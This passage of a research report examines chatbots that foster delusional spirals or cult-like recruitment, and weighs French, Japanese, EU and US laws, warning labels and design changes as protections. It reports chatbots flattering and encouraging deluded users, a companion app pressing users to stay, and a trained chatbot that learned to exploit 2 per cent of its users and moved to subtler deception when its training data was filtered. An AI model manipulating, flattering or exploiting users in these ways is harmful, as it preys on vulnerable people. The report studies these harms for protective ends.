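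To go further, researchers could simulate users who bring ordinary tasks to a model with no stored memories, and count how often it claims to have woken up. The simulated users would then refuse to post anything on its behalf. A model that only mirrors its users should drop the subject at that point, so further attempts would suggest that it recruits. Testing real people would be harder. Lopez considered giving volunteers a seed and watching what happened, but suspected that a proper warning would deter or protect most susceptible people.

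Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, lets AI agents post while humans are supposed only to watch. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) describes how the agents there appeared to found their own religion, Crustafarianism. But people set up these agents and give them instructions, so a human may have asked for a religion, and the case doesn't show that agents would found one unprompted.

On present evidence, the models supplied much of the doctrine and sometimes encouraged users to spread it. This had the effect of recruitment, at least for the minority of users who took on projects. The evidence that any persona was trying to win converts is much weaker. It is mainly what the personas wrote about themselves, and Lopez, who takes seriously the idea that the personas may have feelings, gives those statements more weight than many researchers would.

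### Groups that use chatbots on purpose

Some Spiralists have built custom chatbots to preserve the doctrine, according to Brinsa. This may be the closest a fringe group has come to using chatbots to win followers, but there is no sign that the bots won many.

Established religions have gone much further. Longbeard, a Catholic start-up in Rome, scans old books and manuscripts for Magisterium AI, a chatbot that answers from a selected library of Catholic teaching. Longbeard's head hopes the Pope will see the company "as his soldiers", according to *Will chatbots supplant the advice of imams and priests* (2026). Open Forum lists chatbots for Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Jews, and one for Sikhs, whose governing body has banned AI depictions of the Sikh gurus.

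A user of Magisterium AI can easily tell which church's teaching it offers. This may be harder to tell with the AI-generated preachers described in *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI — and millions are listening* (Anis, 2026). Someone who follows one of them online may not realise that the teacher doesn't exist, or know who is behind the account. An audience of millions doesn't show that anyone has joined anything, though, and nobody seems to have tracked these listeners to find out.

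No one seems to have documented a cult using a chatbot to recruit members, either. The romance-baiting gangs that Gressel and colleagues studied show that an organised group can use AI to win a stranger's trust over several weeks. The gangs want money, which a victim can send from home. A cult that wanted full-time members would still need people to meet them and somewhere for them to live.

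## Evidence on protection: laws, warnings and changes to the systems

After more than 70 members of the Order of the Solar Temple died in murders and suicides in the 1990s, France looked for a way to prosecute cult leaders. In 2001 it passed a law that punishes them for what they do to people, whatever their beliefs. Japan has since tried a different approach, and legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to regulate chatbots.

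### Laws against exploiting weakness

Under the French law, a prosecutor must show that the accused fraudulently took advantage of someone's ignorance or weakness, and that this led the person to do something seriously harmful to themselves or to neglect something they needed to do. Signing away a house or giving up chemotherapy could qualify.

The law protects minors, and people whose vulnerability due to age, illness, disability or pregnancy is known or apparent to the accused. It also protects people in a state of "subjection", which results from serious or repeated pressure or from techniques that impair judgement. The Ministère de la Justice's *Prévention et lutte contre les dérives sectaires* (2024), a circular to prosecutors, defines subjection as complete dependence on another person or submission to them.

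The law's list of vulnerabilities does not include bereavement or loneliness. A healthy 45-year-old widow who gives her savings to a guru a month after the funeral is not legally vulnerable, unless her grief has made her ill. The prosecutor would instead have to prove that the guru had brought her into subjection.

According to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, the 2001 offence did not cover people harmed by subjection itself, for example through damage to their health. The amendment, Journal officiel's *LOI no 2024-420 du 10 mai 2024* (2024), makes it a crime to put or keep someone in subjection if this seriously damages their health or leads them to a seriously harmful act. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of €375,000. It rises to five years and €750,000 if the offender leads a group devoted to such practices, acts online, or targets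 a minor or vulnerable person.

The Assemblée nationale also cites nine signs of mental control drawn up by the psychiatrist Philippe-Jean Parquet, who considered any five sufficient. They include a break with earlier values and relationships, and an inability to take in other people's opinions. Someone deep in a delusional spiral might well show five. But a chatbot cannot be tried, so prosecutors would have to charge a person or company, and French law generally requires intent for offences like this one.

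Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, avoids part of that problem. It bans AI systems using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". Under both bans, the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, but nobody has to prove that the company wanted to harm anyone.

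The European Commission's guidelines say that temporary unemployment and heavy debt can count as social or economic situations. They exclude loneliness because anyone can be lonely, and the same reasoning seems to exclude bereavement. A company that exploited loneliness or bereavement could still break the ban on manipulative techniques.

*Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) considered how Article 5 would apply to a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. Krook thought it would be difficult to attribute his death to the chatbot because he was already in despair. But Article 5 only requires that harm be likely, so a regulator could test a chatbot on many simulated users without having to prove what caused one man's death. It may be harder to prove that the techniques were "purposefully" manipulative if the chatbot learned to flatter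 people in training and nobody intended it to.

The suspect in the 2022 assassination of Japan's former prime minister Shinzo Abe said his mother's large donations to the Unification Church were a motive. Japan's parliament then passed a law on donations, only nine days after the cabinet approved the bill, according to Yoshida (2023) in *The Act on the Prevention of Malicious Donation Solicitations by Organizations enacted*.

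Japan's *Act on Preventing Unjust Solicitation of Donations by Corporations* (2022) separates general duties from prohibited acts. Organisations have a duty not to suppress a donor's free will or leave the donor's family unable to support itself. The prohibited acts include refusing to let someone leave and claiming special spiritual insight to exploit a fear of disaster. They also include telling a socially inexperienced person who has romantic feelings for the fundraiser that the relationship will end unless they donate. Donors can cancel a gift they made because one of these acts distressed them.

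The Japanese law has no general list of vulnerable people. A donor's grief alone doesn't make a request for money illegal, but a fundraiser who told a widow that her children would die too unless she gave money could break the law. A donor who still believes in the group is unlikely to ask for the money back, so the law also lets people whom the donor has a duty to support use the donor's right to cancel. According to an official outline from Japanese Law Translation, they can do this even to cover support payments that are not yet due.

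New York and California passed the first US state laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a plan for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's, in force since January 2026, also requires a plan for suicidal users, and a clear notice if a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Neither law does much about persuasion itself, and California's legislators dropped a clause against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals.

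| Law | What someone has to prove | Whom it treats as vulnerable | Bereavement and loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2001 | Abuse of weakness that led to a seriously harmful act or omission | Minors; people whose age, illness, disability or pregnancy makes them vulnerable; people in subjection | Not listed |
| France, 2024 | Subjection that seriously damaged health or led to a seriously harmful act | Anyone in subjection | Not listed, but may help explain the subjection |
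| Japan, 2022 | A prohibited act that distressed the donor into giving | No general list | Not listed, but exploiting a grieving person's fears may count |
| EU, manipulative techniques | A banned technique, distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm | Anyone | May help show that the technique was harmful |
| EU, vulnerability | Exploitation, distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm | People vulnerable through age, disability or social or economic situation | Loneliness excluded by the guidelines |
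| New York and California | A missing notice or safety plan | Suicidal users; in California, also known minors | No special rule |

There is little evidence on whether these laws prevent harm. The Assemblée nationale reports 878 cases of abuse of people in subjection between 2016 and 2022, involving 1,065 victims. These figures don't show how many cases ended in a conviction or whether the law deterred anyone.

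France's anti-cult agency received 4,571 reports and enquiries in 2024 and referred 45 cases (about 1 per cent) to prosecutors, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Dérives sectaires en santé* (2025). Some of the others went to health authorities or were only requests for advice. Reports have more than doubled since 2015, but this could be because more people know about the agency, not because cults are doing more harm.

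Japan's right to cancel has a different weakness, which is that people may not use it. In one study of American consumer law, only about 1 per cent of customers with a written right to cancel a purchase did so. Donors who come to feel cheated may be more motivated to cancel than customers who regret a purchase, but they first have to change their minds about the group.

### Warnings before and during a conversation

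The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea of inoculation in the early 1960s, partly because of fears about prisoners being brainwashed in Korea. He gave people weak arguments against beliefs they had never heard anyone question, such as the value of brushing their teeth, and showed them how to answer those arguments. They later resisted a stronger attack better than people who had only read arguments supporting those beliefs.

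A 2010 review of research on inoculation and forewarning found an average effect of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who has had a warning resists persuasion better than about 65 in 100 people who haven't. A later analysis of 33 experiments with 37,025 people found that playing games or watching videos about manipulative tactics made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious of news in general.

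However, the benefit can begin to fade within about two weeks, though reminders help. This is a problem for someone who talks to a chatbot every night for months. Nobody seems to have taught randomly chosen students about cult tactics and then counted how many joined a cult. Such a trial would need a huge number of students, because few would ever meet a recruiter. The French amendment promotes school lessons on cults without such evidence.

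A warning during the conversation can't fade in the same way. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money towards risky investments. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. A tag under each manipulative reply then labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. They could click on a reply to see the exact phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim.

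People without the labels moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, while people with them moved 3.3 points, or 78 per cent less. The labels also lowered trust in the chatbot's intentions from 5.0 to 3.5 out of 7. Yet only 4.6 per cent of messages from people who saw the labels challenged the chatbot's motives, and about 40 per cent showed no resistance.

The labels were accurate because the chatbot had to choose a tactic and an aim before each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. A scammer's chatbot would not display its tactics. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels matched theirs little more often than chance would predict.

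The trial also had no honest chatbot, so we can't tell whether the labels helped people recognise manipulation or just made them distrust anything the chatbot said. If false labels on an honest chatbot had the same effect, people would reject good advice too. Researchers could test this by adding an honest chatbot and falsely labelling some of its replies.

Reminders that a chatbot isn't human are a much weaker warning. Krook cites research suggesting that such reminders can even deepen people's trust. They also don't address what many people in delusional spirals believe, which is that they are talking to an AI that has become conscious.

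### Getting people out

Deprogramming people against their will was dangerous. Jason Scott, a member of a Pentecostal church in Washington State, pretended to give in after several days of deprogramming and then escaped. In 1995 a jury awarded him nearly $5 million, and the damages helped bankrupt the Cult Awareness Network, which had referred his mother to the deprogrammer.

By then many counsellors had turned to voluntary exit counselling. The family usually asks the member to meet someone who knows the group, often a former member. They discuss its history, doctrine and tactics, and the member is free to walk out. This is much easier to defend, but there seems to be no controlled trial comparing it with waiting. Waiting often works, since most of the people who joined after Barker's workshops left within two years without such help.

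Former members who were deprogrammed viewed their groups more negatively than those who left unaided. Deprogramming may have taught them this view or freed them to express it. Parents may also have paid for deprogramming mainly when a group was doing unusual harm. Comparing the two sets of former members can't distinguish between these explanations.

Brooks left his delusional spiral after getting a second opinion from Gemini, and James left his after reading about Brooks in a newspaper, without anyone forcing them. The support group for people who have been through spirals does some of what exit counselling does, because its members have had the same experience. Families might also do better to help a person find an independent check than to insist that the chatbot is lying, though nobody seems to have tested this.

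However, using a second chatbot to check the first is risky. Gemini had also encouraged Brooks at first, and someone who pastes in the first chatbot's enthusiastic summary may get another enthusiastic reply.

Companies can also end a user's relationship with a model by withdrawing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but this gives users no more choice than deprogramming gave cult members.

### Changing the chatbot

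In October 2025, OpenAI published some of the most detailed company figures on the effects of changing a chatbot, alongside its estimate of how many users show signs of psychosis or mania. It had updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 clinicians, who then compared its replies with GPT-4o's in difficult conversations. They judged that GPT-5 gave 39 per cent fewer unsatisfactory replies than GPT-4o about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 52 per cent fewer about suicide and self-harm, and 42 per cent fewer about emotional reliance on the chatbot.

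These are substantial improvements in what the chatbot wrote, but the figures don't show whether fewer people had delusions or whether anyone sought help sooner. OpenAI also set the standard for a satisfactory reply, and the clinicians agreed with each other only about three-quarters of the time.

Randomised trials give better evidence on specific changes to AI systems. In Cheng's experiments, less flattering replies left people more willing to make up after a quarrel. In the conspiracy trials by Costello and colleagues, requiring GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about 60 per cent less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but nearly as effective as before at arguing against them.

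The goodbye experiment tested a simpler change. People left much sooner after a plain farewell than after the companion said it had one more thing to tell them. A company could remove that line from its app without knowing which users are lonely. But users would then spend less time in the app, and the company may have included the line to prevent that.

There is less evidence for limiting how long people talk. OpenAI added reminders to take a break in August 2025, and both states' laws now require some kind of periodic reminder. The four-week trial can't show whether a limit would help, because it didn't randomly assign how long people talked. A limit might have interrupted Brooks's long days on ChatGPT, but it might also have sent him to another chatbot, or cut off someone else who had nobody to talk to that night. A company could test this fairly easily by giving randomly chosen adults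 a daily limit they could override, then measuring their sleep, loneliness and contact with other people.

There is a similar gap in the evidence on detecting distress. Companies can count how often a detector flags suicidal messages, but its value depends on what happens next. A phone number shown in the chat, for example, helps only if people call it. The two US state laws require companies to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts, but neither requires a trial of whether the plan saves lives.

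### Protecting a profile or restricting a tactic

Lawmakers and companies can give extra protection to people who seem susceptible, or forbid certain tactics whoever the target is. The first approach would work best if susceptible people were easy to identify, but there is only weak evidence that cult recruits fit a typical profile.

Even a fairly good test would be wrong about most of the people it flagged. Suppose it identified 60 per cent of the people who would join a cult and wrongly flagged 20 per cent of everyone else. Of 1,000 guests at one of Barker's workshops, about 80 joined. The test would flag 48 of them, miss 32, and also flag 184 people who were going to leave anyway.

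The same test would do far worse on chatbot users, because serious harm is rarer among them. If 100 users in 100,000 were heading for a delusional spiral, the test would find 60 of them and wrongly flag nearly 20,000 others. A company could show them all a gentle message, but it could hardly restrict their accounts or call their families.

A profile also requires the company to infer from private conversations who is ill, grieving or lonely. Many users would object to that even if the company meant well. The information is dangerous because a system that can recognise susceptible people in order to protect them can also exploit them. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to identify and exploit 2 per cent of its users.

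Religious people might have particular reason to worry, because a detector that flagged strange beliefs without measuring distress could misclassify a contented Hare Krishna devotee as a psychiatric patient.

Restricting tactics avoids most of these problems. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) argued for focusing on how an AI persuades people, not only on what happens to them afterwards. They proposed training classifiers to recognise manipulation and rewarding models for avoiding it, but did not test these ideas. They acknowledged that manipulation is hard to separate from honest persuasion in practice. A fitness coach, for instance, may cite sound medical evidence and shame a client in the same session.

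A list of forbidden tactics could also miss a chatbot's hidden aim, which may matter more than its tactics. In the trial by Sabour and colleagues, giving a chatbot psychological tactics added nothing to the effect of its hidden aim. Filtering the training data led one of Williams and colleagues' chatbots to replace some of its lies with a subtler tactic. A rule against hidden aims would be harder to evade than a list of tactics, but regulators would need access to the system's instructions and training to enforce it. The rule would not help in a case like Brooks's, where there was probably no hidden aim.

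The strongest objections to Japan's law concern religious freedom, even though it restricts tactics rather than beliefs. The Unification Church, now called the Family Federation, complains that people who give to religious organisations are being treated as "quasi-incompetent persons", and that this threatens all religions. Duval (2024) argues that the law targets the church without naming it. The church has an obvious interest in the outcome, but secular charities were also uneasy. JNPOC (2022), a Japanese centre for nonprofit organisations, feared that the bill would discourage genuine donations.

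French senators raised similar concerns about the 2024 amendment. In *Projet de loi visant à renforcer la lutte contre les dérives sectaires*, Josende (2023) wrote for the Senate's law committee that disproportionate limits on freedom would give cults' defenders a better argument. The committee thought the new offence overlapped with existing ones, and that investigators needed extra staff and money more than new offences.

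The Assemblée nationale's better answer to the charge of paternalism was that a person under heavy pressure may not have freely consented at all. The prosecutor then has to prove the pressure without treating an unusual way of life as proof of it. The Assemblée also pointed out that the state already makes people wear seat belts, but this is a poor comparison because enforcing a seat belt law doesn't require a court to decide whether someone's devotion is genuine.

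These objections have less force against rules for chatbots. Stopping a companion app from pleading with users to stay doesn't interfere with anyone's worship, and users can still discuss God, spirits or the end of the world. Paternalism is a more serious concern when a chatbot refuses to discuss these subjects, or when a company decides that an adult has talked to its chatbot for long enough.

Current evidence suggests that restricting tactics for everyone is the better starting point. The accuracy rule and the plain farewell both had measurable effects on people, and neither required a company to guess who was susceptible. Extra protection makes most sense when the sign of risk is clear, such as when a user is a child or writes about suicide. In November 2025, for example, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company still has to work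 out who is under 18, which may mean asking adults for identification.
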